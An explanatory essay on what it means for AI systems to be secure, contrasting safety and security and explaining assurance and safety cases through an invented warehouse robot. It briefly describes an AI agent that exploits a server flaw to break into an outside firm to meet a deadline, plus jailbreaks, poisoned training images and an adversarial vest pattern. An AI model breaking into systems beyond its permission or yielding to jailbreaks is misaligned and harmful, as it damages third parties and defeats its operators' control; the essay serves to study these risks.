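# Security of AI systems as assurance that they do what they should without causing harm

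## The definition and the terms it rests on

In the broad sense, an AI system is secure when there is good reason to believe that it will do what it should without causing harm. The harm can have any cause, including a software mistake, poor training data, an unforeseen situation or a deliberate attack. Most engineers use "security" more narrowly, to mean protection against attack. *Requirements for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Kaur, Uslu and Durresi, 2021), for example, uses the word for a model's protection from outside attacks. Freedom from accidental harm is usually called "safety". The broad sense of security covers both, and it also includes assurance, meaning confidence based on evidence and argument.

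A well-known official wording of the idea comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel the European Commission appointed. Its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements. Under one of these, technical robustness and safety, the group wrote in a paragraph headed "Fallback plan and general safety" that a system must do what it is supposed to do "without harming living beings or the environment".

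In the same paragraph, the group called for organisations to set up processes to clarify and assess the risks of using AI systems, with stronger safeguards for larger risks. It also wanted a fallback plan, such as bringing in a human operator when something goes wrong. These measures make sense because nobody can tell by inspecting a finished system that it will do no harm, but people can work out beforehand how it might cause harm, how likely that is and what would limit the damage. The guidelines are not legally binding.

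Small changes in wording considerably alter what the definition requires. Dacon (2023), in *Are You Worthy of My Trust?*, restates the passage as performance "as intended without harming humans or the environment". This version no longer names animals, and it replaces "supposed to" with "intended", which points to the people who built the system. Dacon also presents harmless performance as a result of the processes for explaining risk, whereas the expert group listed the two side by side. The group's arrangement seems better, since a company can assess a risk correctly and release the product anyway. Broader versions of the definition add resources, including data, money and machines, to what a system must not damage.

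### The older root in dependable computing

The idea is older than the debate about AI ethics. Specialists in fault-tolerant computers formed a joint committee on terminology in 1980, and the work led to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a long paper of definitions that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published in 2004. They meant the definitions to fit anything from a single logic gate to a network of computers with human operators and users.

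Dependability is the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. Under an alternative definition, a system is dependable if it can avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Safety is one attribute of dependability, defined as "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment". The others are availability (the system is ready to give correct service), reliability (it continues to give correct service), integrity (nobody has altered it improperly) and maintainability (people can modify and repair it).

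This clearly resembles the 2019 sentence, but the threshold is different. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of the service, or too great to compare with it. A failure is minor when the harm is about as great as the benefit. They call a system "fail-safe" if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, so a fail-safe system could still cause minor injuries. The comparison also ignores whether the person harmed is the one who benefits, and they may be different people.

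The expert group set no threshold for harm, so its definition, taken literally, would exclude every forklift truck. Later definitions restored a threshold. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a 2025 paper that uses the vocabulary of the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, operated within a defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes, that it will introduce no "unacceptable risks", and that both will hold throughout its life. This threshold depends mostly on the word "unacceptable", as the older definition's does on "catastrophic", and neither word establishes who decides which risks are acceptable.

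### A warehouse robot

An invented example, with invented numbers, helps to distinguish the terms. A company builds a robot that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also work. A model detects people in images from the robot's front camera. It learned to do this from many labelled images, not from rules written by a programmer. When the model detects someone in the robot's path, the robot slows down and steers around them or waits. A separate proximity sensor, which has no learned parts, covers cases where the model misses someone. It cuts power to the wheels and applies the brakes if anything comes within one metre. The robot moves slowly near the packing tables and at full speed in the long aisles. Every month the company retrains the model on new images from the warehouse, because the stock, lighting and work clothes change.

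Harm is injury or damage to people, property, other resources or the environment, such as a broken foot or a crushed pallet. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* defines harm more broadly, including undesirable effects on society and on "mission outcomes". But if a late delivery counts as harm, then every failure to do the job is also a harm, and the two parts of the definition of security (doing what it should and causing no harm) are no longer distinct. For the robot, it is more useful to keep them separate.

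A hazard is a potential source of harm. Here the hazard is a heavy machine moving through a space where people walk. It exists all day, even on days when no accident happens.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Suppose the robot meets a person 200 times a day. The camera model misses one person in 1,000, and the proximity sensor fails to stop the robot in time after one miss in 500. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the likelihood of a collision is one in 500,000 encounters, or about one every seven years. The severity depends on speed and load, so a collision at a crawl and one at full speed are different risks even if they are equally likely. Independence is a shaky assumption because a cloud of dust could blind the camera and the sensor together, and then multiplying the two rates would give much too low a figure.

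The provider is the company that builds the robot and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, not the firm that buys it and runs it in a warehouse. Deployment means putting the system into real use. This includes selling it to a customer and also the provider's first use of the robot among its own staff in its own storeroom, because people there can get hurt just as badly.

### What a system "should" do

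"Supposed to" leaves open who decides what the system should do. The standard could be a written specification, the purpose for which the provider designed and described the system, or what the people around it need, and these differ even in ordinary situations.

Say the specification requires the camera model to detect at least 999 of every 1,000 standing or walking adults in a fixed set of test images. The manual gives the robot's intended purpose as moving pallets in aisles it shares with trained staff. The people in the building need the goods to arrive and nobody to get hurt.

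A worker kneels to pick up a dropped carton. The model does not detect him, and the proximity sensor stops the robot a short distance from his back. The system met its specification, since the test covers standing and walking adults and the model still passes it. But it failed its intended purpose, because trained staff can be expected to kneel. A month later, the robot bumps into a six-year-old at a warehouse family day. This time the system failed only by the standard of need, since the provider can also point out that the manual covers only trained staff.

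Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a system's function, which is what people intend it to do, from its functional specification, which is somebody's attempt to describe that function. A system can comply with its specification and still deliver a service that its users find unacceptable. The fault then lies in the specification, and may be an omission, an unwarranted assumption or even a typing error. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, by its consequences, and that failures "can be subjective and disputable". The kneeling worker is an example in which somebody left a posture out of the test set and nobody noticed until the robot came too close.

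Need is the only standard under which the child counts, which is a reason to prefer it, but nobody can list everything that everyone near a machine might need from it. Without that list, nobody can test whether the machine meets the standard. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes a related point in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011): without requirements, stated or assumed, there can be no failure, because any behaviour is acceptable.

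So in practice people bound the claim. The 2025 definition of assurance covers a system only "while operating within its defined scope". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) similarly proposes that developers and auditors define an operational envelope, the set of conditions under which they expect the system to behave as intended. According to that paper, most assessments of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering any such envelope. Evidence can support a bounded claim, so the intended purpose in a stated setting is probably the most workable reading of "should". But the provider draws the boundary and may be tempted to include only the cases that already work. Need can then be used to check the boundary. For example, if families visit the warehouse every summer, a manual that mentions only trained staff does not match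 the setting in which the system operates.

### What counts as resources and as environment

In the engineering literature, the things to be protected go well beyond the fuel or raw materials that the word "resources" suggests. Leveson counts losses of equipment, mission, money and information as well as deaths and injuries, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* lists "assets" alongside human lives and the natural environment.

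In the warehouse example, the robot could damage equipment and property by denting racking or crushing stock. A faulty script in the monthly retraining could destroy data by overwriting the inventory records. If the same script got stuck in a loop, it could rent cloud computing capacity all weekend and run up a bill that nobody approved, or, if it ran on the warehouse's own servers, use up capacity that the ordering system needs. A robot that floods a shared wireless network with video could disable the door controls of the firm next door, which has no contract with the provider. Nobody is hurt in any of these cases, so an assessment that looked only for injuries would miss them all.

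A system does harm when it takes resources its operators did not allot to it, or when it destroys or blocks what others rely on. Retraining, for example, needs computing time, and a job that stays within its budget harms nobody by using it. Someone therefore has to write the allotment down. If the retraining job has no budget, the provider and its customer have no agreed way to tell whether a large bill means something went wrong.

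"Environment" is also ambiguous. Avižienis and colleagues use the word for everything outside a system's boundary that interacts with it: hardware, other software, people, and the physical world with its natural phenomena. In the warehouse, this includes the floor, the racking, the workers, the wireless network and the ordering system. They also list intruders as part of the environment. The system can therefore damage its environment or be damaged by it.

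In the expert group's phrase "living beings or the environment", "the environment" is better read as nature. One of the group's seven requirements is societal and environmental well-being, under which AI systems should be sustainable and take other living beings into account. Dacon uses the same sense and looks at energy use, water consumption and greenhouse gas emissions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* uses "environment" for both nature and a system's surroundings in one sentence. There, safety aims to keep a system from harming "its environment", typically to protect human lives, "the natural environment" or assets, so nature is one part of the surroundings.

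Which sense of "environment" is used affects which effects people look for. A dented warehouse rack is damage to the system's surroundings but trivial as damage to nature. The electricity for twelve retraining runs a year matters mainly as damage to nature, because its effects don't appear on the warehouse floor. Battery acid in the drain counts as both. It seems safest to read the word broadly and specify, for each claim, which surroundings and which part of nature it covers.

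### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Leveson argues that trying to make the robot safe by making every part of it work as specified, nearly all the time, confuses reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. She holds that a system can have either property without the other, and that improving one sometimes makes the other worse.

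Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed on Mars. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines, as required, and the craft fell. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had missed the interaction between them, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

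A system can also be safe but unreliable. A machine that fails into a harmless state can fail often without hurting anyone. Human operators sometimes prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure that is wrong for the circumstances, which is unreliable behaviour with a safe result. The warehouse robot would be safe but unreliable if its proximity sensor reacted to every loose strip of plastic wrap. Pallets would arrive late, but no one would get hurt. The robot could become unsafe, though, if the delays led a supervisor under pressure to tape over the sensor.

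One could object that Leveson's result depends on a narrow definition of failure. For her, a component that meets its written requirements has not failed. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the function, so in their terms the lander's software did fail, because of a fault in its specification, and a truly reliable lander would have landed. This part of the disagreement is about words. But another of her examples holds under either definition. A chemical plant can reliably perform its function of making chemicals while it releases toxic material into the surroundings. Leveson explains that producing chemicals is a requirement, derived from the reason the plant exists, whereas not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint on how the plant may operate. Meeting the requirement is no evidence about whether the plant meets the constraint. Engineers could write the constraint into the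 function, but somebody must first think of it, and Leveson wants them to concentrate on that step.

Constraints can also conflict with requirements and with each other. The doors of an automated train must stay closed unless the train is standing at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency. When the robot's camera image is unclear, stopping protects people, but continuing gets the pallet delivered. The provider must decide how unclear the image can be before the robot stops. Better engineering, such as a better camera, can make this choice come up less often but cannot remove it.

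In a later column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Leveson goes further, writing that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She adds that none of the hundreds she has seen in forty years came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This is one expert's reading of many accident reports, not a systematic count. It also comes mostly from software that people wrote line by line, so it may apply only in part to learned components. Nobody can write down complete requirements for what a person looks like in an image. A camera model can have a sensible requirement, such as detecting people, and still fail as a component by missing a standing adult in good light, for reasons its developers can't reconstruct. The robot could therefore fail because a requirement is wrong, as with the kneeling worker, or because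 the model meets a correct requirement only most of the time.

Her claim that safety belongs to the whole system carries over much better. She points out that software cannot injure anyone on its own, since it only sends signals to something physical. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket, but its reuse in the Ariane 5 led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. In her other example, someone who fires a gun in an empty desert, pointing it away from himself, endangers nobody, but firing the same gun in the same way in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe, even though the gun is just as reliable.

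This can easily go wrong after a monthly retraining, without any visible decline. Suppose the old camera model misses ten people in every 10,000 encounters, nearly all near the packing tables, where the robot crawls and the proximity sensor has time to stop it. The new model misses only four, so it is more than twice as good by the measure the team watches. But two of those four misses happen in the long aisles, where the robot runs at full speed and needs two metres to stop, and the sensor reaches only one metre. With the new model and the same sensor, collisions go from about one in seven years to about one every 25 days.

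## How safety and security differ

A warehouse robot might injure more people in collisions after its camera model's monthly retraining. Most engineers would call this a safety failure if it happened by accident, and a security failure if a saboteur had slipped doctored images into the training data. They draw this line in two ways. One is by whether somebody meant to do harm, and the other is by whether the system harms its surroundings or the surroundings harm the system. The two criteria usually give the same answer, so people seldom say which they are using, but they differ in some cases that matter for AI.

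### Accidents and attacks

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by intent. They define an AI system as safe if it operates without "causing unintended harmful outcomes" to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define it as secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A secure system keeps its confidentiality (only authorised people can read its secrets), integrity and availability under attack.

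A message from Alice to Bob illustrates the difference between safety and security. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice also sends a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from it. Bob calculates the checksum of what he receives, and if it differs from hers, he knows that something changed on the way. This works against noise because a random error will rarely leave the checksum matching. It fails against Eve, who intercepts the message and can send Bob a different one with a matching checksum. Alice therefore needs a message authentication code, which is like a checksum but can only be calculated with a secret key that she and Bob share. Eve can still alter the message, but she can't produce the code that would make Bob accept it.

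The robot's maker has the same problem whenever it sends a new camera model to the warehouse over the internet. A checksum would catch a damaged download. An authentication code would also catch a file that somebody had swapped, so here one tool protects against both accidents and attacks. Security tools don't prevent every kind of accident, though, since cryptography can't fix a camera model that fails to detect kneeling workers.

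*The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) similarly defines safety as "freedom from accident or losses" and security as freedom from adversarial failures. By these definitions, a leak of personal data does not directly involve safety, and an injury from a device's physical fault does not involve security if the fault is unrelated to its software. But "losses" includes those caused by an attacker, so a crash caused by a hacker is a failure of both safety and security.

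### Which way the harm runs

The other approach distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm, regardless of motive. Safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment does to the system. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, takes this distinction from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study the assurance of critical systems. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) make nearly the same distinction in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, where a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is a safety matter and the theft of sensitive training data is a security matter.

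Taken literally, this formula defines security too broadly. Rats that chew through a network cable are part of the environment and harm the system, but few people would call them a security threat. Zhao concedes that the formula isn't a complete definition. Qi and colleagues avoid the problem by saying that security protects a system from "malicious external actors", which makes intent part of the definition again.

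Engineers outside AI ran into this confusion much earlier. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, reviewed existing definitions of both words and combined the two distinctions in one grid. Here is a two-by-two version with examples from the warehouse:

| | The surroundings harm the system | The system harms its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| **By accident** | Dust from a torn sack ruins the camera | The robot fails to detect a worker and hits him |
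| **On purpose** | A competitor steals the camera model | An intruder takes control of the robot and drives it into the racking |

If safety and security are distinguished by intent, the top row is safety and the bottom row is security. If they are distinguished by direction, the left column is security and the right column is safety. Both approaches therefore count the undetected worker as safety and the stolen model as security, but they disagree about the ruined camera and the hijacked robot. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet applied their framework to the power grid, nuclear power generation and telecommunications, and found that the definitions in these sectors overlapped and were inconsistent. A team can avoid arguing over the two terms by saying which box it means.

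The grid also helps to find a gap in the definitions by Lin and colleagues. Suppose a fraudster gets a hundred scam letters from a chatbot. He intends the harm, so it isn't an "unintended" outcome, but he has only used the chatbot, not attacked its data, algorithms or operations. Neither definition covers this case, although elsewhere in the paper Lin and colleagues assign deliberate misuse to security. Classifying the case by the direction of harm is simpler. It is a safety problem because the system helps to harm people outside it.

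### The case for one broad concept

Attacks can cause accidents. Zhao gives the examples of a cyberattack that disables a train's brakes and one that changes the dose a medical device delivers. Qi and colleagues describe this as a causal chain from a security failure to the kind of harm that safety work tries to prevent. Safety features can also weaken security. Zhao points out that emergency maintenance passwords, remote diagnostic connections and software update channels all exist partly for safety, and all give attackers a way in. If the warehouse added a radio-controlled button that stops every robot at once, a stranger with a transmitter might be able to shut the warehouse down.

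Anyone who vouches for a system therefore has to consider every cause of harm. Zhao gives the example of a safety case for a self-driving car, a structured argument backed by evidence that the car is safe enough. Part of the argument is that the car has a protective measure for every hazardous situation its makers identified. Then an attacker gets past the check on software updates and installs one that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. This security weakness defeats the safety claim, and a reviewer who considered only breakdowns and bad weather would have missed it.

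Some assessment schemes combine safety and security. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, has a single "Safety and Security" dimension. It covers accidental injury and property damage, the falsification of data that an application needs, and the risk that new threats appear or established safeguards become less effective. The catalogue still lists these as separate risk areas, so the assessor has to examine each.

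Many languages use one word for both safety and security. Sarah Spiekermann, who writes on safety, security and privacy, lists German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Swedish *säkerhet*, and thinks most languages do the same. Qi and colleagues add Chinese *anquan* and Russian *bezopasnost*. This is weak support for a broad concept of security, since a language can lack a word for a distinction that its speakers need. Spiekermann treats the shared word as a source of confusion.

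Zhao wants Chinese engineers to stop using *anquan* for both safety and security and to call security *anbao*, a word that already refers to the protection of people and institutions. Without a separate word, he argues, the difference is lost in requirement templates, review checklists and databases, where no colleague can explain what the writer meant. He would keep the names of existing laws and standards, which limits the reform considerably. China's laws on cybersecurity and data use *anquan* in their titles, and a foreign reader of China's rules for releasing AI will still have to work out the meaning from context. Zhao supports his case with reasoning and examples but offers no count of reviews that went wrong because of the word.

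### Why attackers need separate treatment

Accidents happen at some rate, which engineers can estimate from enough data. An attacker, however, looks for an input that makes the system fail and then uses it repeatedly. Qi and colleagues write that a one-in-a-million accidental failure may happen every time once an attacker controls the conditions that trigger it.

The robot's figures illustrate the same point. The estimate of one collision in about seven years assumes that the camera model detects nearly everyone. Suppose a saboteur finds a printed pattern that makes the camera model miss anyone wearing it, and gets that pattern onto the new staff vests. The camera model now misses everyone, leaving only the proximity sensor, which fails once in 500 encounters. At 200 encounters a day, that means a collision every two and a half days on average. The average miss rate the company measured before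 the vests arrived was correct, but the company could not have predicted these collisions from it. If the saboteur also finds a way to blind the sensor, the workers have no protection.

The mathematics differs accordingly. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a model, x for a situation it meets, and L(θ, x) for the loss, a measure of how bad the result is. Researchers who study accidents usually look for the θ that minimises the average loss over the situations that occur in ordinary use, while those who study attacks look for the θ that minimises the largest loss over all the situations an adversary could create. Qi and colleagues call the second problem a minimax game, because the defender minimises what the attacker maximises. They also note that researchers judge defences against attack as almost pass or fail. One successful attack is often enough to discredit a defence, whereas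 a measure that prevents nine accidents in ten is worth having.

This difference between average and worst case is the best reason to keep safety and security apart, but there are also practical ones. Safety engineers study breakdowns, human error and accident scenarios, while security engineers study adversaries, access rights and software weaknesses, often through threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). Few people are expert in both. They also differ in how much secrecy they need. Qi and colleagues recall that when the United States considered sharing nuclear know-how with other countries, it often found safety techniques easier to share, because details of nuclear security could expose weaknesses in its own systems.

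Legal responsibility may also depend on the difference between safety and security. According to Qi and colleagues, a US court could hold a company liable if it releases a model without guardrails (measures to prevent harmful output) and someone comes to harm. But if the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed the guardrails, the user's act might break the causal link between the company and the harm. They add caveats because the law on AI liability is unsettled.

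### Managing both together

Qi and colleagues leave the definitions open, but want everyone who manages AI risks to state both objectives explicitly, because people working on safety and people working on security tend to forget each other's objective. Their example from regulation is medical devices. US manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, yet the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. Their example from AI is a 2023 technical report on large language models by Touvron and colleagues, in which "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times, the latter never in connection with attacks on AI. These counts don't show how much work the developers did on security, but they do suggest what the developers thought readers would ask about.

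Qi and colleagues' advice on testing follows from the difference between average and worst cases. Developers commonly use red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a system into bad behaviour, but early red-teaming of language models seldom included the attacks that security researchers study. Qi and colleagues therefore ask testers to specify the kind of adversary they are considering. They also recommend judging a safeguard separately for ordinary users and for attackers. Training a model to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, even though a determined person can get round it. Similarly, a defence that fails against a skilled attacker may still protect against everyday natural distortions. Where a failure would be catastrophic, however, they think only robust security is enough, because the harm must stay within bounds even in the worst case.

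Improving security sometimes reduces safety. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs an attacker might construct, makes the model harder to fool but can also lower its accuracy on normal inputs. The robot's camera model, for example, might resist the printed pattern but miss more workers in plain vests. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely sabotage is in this warehouse, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

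A single procedure may not be the right way to cover both safety and security. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, observe that no unified method has been widely adopted. They attribute this to oversimplification, because such methods tend to disregard differences between the two professions' processes, language and philosophies. Their alternative, as Zhao summarises it, keeps the two kinds of work fairly independent but has the teams exchange information at set points. In the warehouse, the security team would have to tell the safety team that someone could tamper with the training images, and the safety team would have to explain which errors in the camera model could injure a worker. This seems more realistic than one combined discipline, though it depends on each team knowing what the other needs to hear.

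### Three hard cases

A curious teenager types an elaborate story into a chatbot to see whether it will explain how to build a bomb, and it does. This is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its guardrails. The teenager meant to get past the guardrails but not to hurt anyone. The intent test is unclear here because "intentional" can refer to the act or to the harm. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area in such cases and cite Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that casual users gave adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement.

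The direction of the harm is a better way to tell the two apart. The user broke a protection inside the system, which is a security failure, and any harm the instructions later did to others would be a safety failure. Critics of jailbreak research object that the bomb recipes models produce are naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail still failed, and that the same failure in a more capable model could do real damage. They seem right, and ignoring the teenager's motives also makes practical sense, because the provider usually can't see them and the same story will work for someone with worse motives.

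Someone could poison the images for the camera model's monthly retraining with no particular victim in mind, so that the only effect is lower accuracy overall. Qi and colleagues class this as an attack on availability, since the owner may end up without a usable model. It is a security failure under both tests because the act was deliberate and harmed the system.

Whether it is also a safety failure depends on which errors the model makes. If the model now reports people who aren't there, the robot stops needlessly and is unreliable but still safe. If it misses one person in 100 instead of one in 1,000, collisions become ten times as frequent, about one every eight months. In the broad sense of security, the system has failed in both cases because it no longer does what it should.

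A company that sees only a drop in its model's accuracy can't tell whether someone sabotaged the training images or a contractor labelled them carelessly. The engineers need to know the cause to classify the failure as one of security or safety, and to choose a remedy. After careless labelling, they can correct the labels and retrain. After sabotage, they also have to find out who can change the images, or the next model may be just as bad. A more careful saboteur could make the model fail only on chosen images, with hardly any change in its average accuracy.

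An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. Suppose the warehouse company tells one to get the new training images labelled by Friday. When the labelling firm's server rejects its password, the agent finds an unpatched flaw, breaks in and fetches the labels. Nobody told it to break in or wanted it to. AI agents did break into the computers of outside organisations in 2026.

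For the warehouse company this is an accident, because there is no human attacker. Lin and colleagues would presumably classify it under safety, where they put misaligned objectives (goals that differ from what people wanted). But the labelling firm has suffered an intrusion. An outsider got into its server without permission, and the firm has to close the flaw, change its passwords and check what else the outsider touched, just as it would if the intruder were a person. So the firm can reasonably call this a security incident, even though nobody instructed the program to intrude.

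The direction of harm is a better way to tell safety from security, as long as we specify which system we mean. The agent harmed its surroundings, so its developer has a safety failure. The labelling firm's server was harmed by its surroundings, so the firm has a security failure. The same event can be both because each label applies to a different system.

Average failure rates usually suit accidents, but this case is also an exception to that. They are a poor fit for attackers, who search for a way through and try another when the first one fails. An agent under pressure to finish a task can do the same without malice. A company that has watched it behave well in 10,000 routine tasks has learned little about what it will do when a locked server keeps it from meeting a deadline. When choosing methods, it may therefore be more useful to ask whether anything is searching for a weak point than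 whether anyone means harm.

### How institutions use the words

The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. Qi and colleagues report that it refers developers to fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and to NIST's own Cybersecurity Framework for security. Intent doesn't fully explain the division, because resilience ordinarily means the ability to withstand trouble or recover from it, whether the trouble is an attack or a power cut.

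The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in full in January 2025 by experts led by Yoshua Bengio, used "safety" much more broadly. As Lin and colleagues quote it, safety included preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". The report defined security narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. By these definitions, the report's example of a chatbot that writes scams would be unsafe but not necessarily insecure. Lin and colleagues trace this broad use of "safety" to early worries about very powerful future systems, when people used the word for protecting humanity from AI in general.

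In November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit, the British government announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. On 14 February 2025, it renamed the body the AI Security Institute. According to Zhao, the government explained the change by saying that national security, criminal misuse and related protective work were central to the institute's mission.

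This reasoning fits the intent test, under which crime belongs to security, but it fits the direction test poorly, because a criminal who uses a model to defraud pensioners harms people outside the system rather than the model. Yet Qi and colleagues had found the institute's earlier definitions of safety and security compatible with the direction test. Only a month before the renaming, the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government supported, had also counted malicious use under safety.

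The new name can be criticized because it seems to leave out accidents, including serious harm a model does with no criminal or hostile state involved. In 2024 Qi and colleagues warned of the opposite mistake, that policymakers might interpret "AI safety" narrowly and leave attacks out of their rules. A name can influence what legislators and the public expect an institute to test, even though it doesn't determine what the institute tests. People who expect tests for accidents and people who expect tests for attacks could both easily overlook an agent that breaks into a server on its own initiative.

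## What counts as assurance

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) defines assurance as justified confidence that a system has the relevant dependability attributes, such as reliability. This excludes confidence in an AI system that rests on poor reasons, such as a polished demonstration or a familiar brand.

*AI Security Assurance* (Shukla, Wen and Katt, 2025), a paper for the European Safety and Reliability Conference (ESREL), defines assurance as confidence that an AI system meets its security and ethical requirements, mitigates risks effectively and stays resilient throughout its life. The ethical requirements include privacy. By this definition, the warehouse robot could lack assurance even if it never touched anyone, for example because the company misused camera footage of its staff.

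The ESREL definition leaves out the word "justified", but Shukla and colleagues expect evidence from security tests, audits and similar checks. The result is an assurance level, from basic if significant risks remain unaddressed to high if controls are strong and residual risk is low. This scale mixes the strength of the evidence with the level of risk. The two are better kept separate, because a company can have excellent evidence that its robot is dangerous, or hardly any evidence about a robot that happens to be harmless. Shukla and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and have yet to validate it on real systems.

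*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* counts a system as assured only once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the main claim about it and have accepted the argument for that claim. Acceptance doesn't make a bad argument good, but requiring it means that someone has to present the argument in a form others can examine, usually a safety case.

### How a safety case works

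A safety case starts with a top claim, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical claim that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI model offline.

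The seven-day claim is split into sub-claims about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. Even if all of these are true, the seven-day claim doesn't follow, because time could pass between one activity and the next. A side-claim is therefore added that the activities follow one another without delay, which gives a reviewer a specific assumption to challenge.

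The evidence for the shutdown claim is a successful test of the emergency procedure, but staff under pressure might not follow it. A doubt like this is a defeater, a reason the argument might fail. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

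Some steps in an argument go from something people can measure to something they want to know. In the same example, the measured fact is that no past attack of a new type caused losses above $1 billion within seven days of its detection, and the conclusion is that an AI-enabled attack wouldn't either. Arguments about learned components contain many such steps, since developers measure how a model performs on test images and want to know how it will perform with people. These steps are usually a good place to look for defeaters.

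### A safety case for the robot

The top claim of a short safety case for the warehouse robot could be that the robot collides with a person in fewer than one of every 100,000 encounters (again, an invented number). The claim would apply to one named warehouse with trained adult staff, the current camera model and the current speed limits. It covers only collisions with people, so the company would need further claims about crushed stock or runaway computing bills.

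Since a collision requires both the camera model and the proximity sensor to fail, the company needs four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The camera model misses fewer than 3 people in 1,000 | 1,000 staged encounters without a miss | Everyone in the trials stood or walked, but staff also kneel |
| After a miss, the sensor fails to stop the robot in time in fewer than 3 cases in 1,000 | 1,000 staged stops without a failure | At full speed the robot needs two metres to stop, and the sensor reaches only one |
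| The camera and the sensor fail independently | Design records that show separate wiring and power | Dust can blind both |
| The robot runs the camera model that the company tested | An authentication code on every model file | The company retrains the model every month |

If all four hold, multiplying the two rates gives fewer than 9 collisions in a million encounters, just inside the target. But the defeaters are serious. The stopping distance is a rebutting defeater because it shows that the sub-claim about the sensor is false in the long aisles. The kneeling staff are an undercutting defeater because the trial results are accurate but are weak evidence about people in another posture. Discovering that a technician had repeated every failed trial and recorded only the second attempt would be an undermining defeater.

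The company can respond by changing the robot, the evidence or the claim. It could lower the speed limit in the aisles until the robot can stop within a metre, and run another thousand trials with people kneeling. Dust is harder to deal with. The company might exclude dusty work from the setting, or record the doubt and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The monthly retraining means somebody has to keep updating the case while the robot is in use.

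The case also needs a reason why one collision in 100,000 encounters is acceptable. At 200 encounters a day, this rate allows about one collision every 500 days, which may be tolerable if the collision is a bump at crawling speed but not if it breaks someone's leg.

In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, a proposal for the Council of Europe, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) describe assurance as three repeated steps. The project team sets goals and determines the properties the system needs to meet them, then works to give the system those properties during design, development and use, and gathers evidence of what it did. A company that starts only after building the system may find that some evidence no longer exists. For example, it may be impossible to find out who labelled the training images if nobody kept a record.

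### Checklists and certificates

A checklist for the robot might include "emergency stop fitted" and "training data documented". Checklists are quick to use and keep people from forgetting things. However, an inspector can tick every item even if no one has explained why the items together make the robot safe.

Separate checklists for separate teams can also leave a risk unchecked. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* gives the example of a security team that looks only for familiar software weaknesses, while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither team considers that a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously, so the robot passes both reviews. A safety case can miss this too, but its top claim covers collisions from any cause, so a reviewer has grounds to ask about manipulated images.

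A certificate is a statement by a recognised body that a product or process meets a standard. It is useful to a warehouse owner who lacks the time and expertise to check a long argument. A good standard also saves work, because experts can decide once for many products how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues cite ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software, and say that frontier AI has no such standard.

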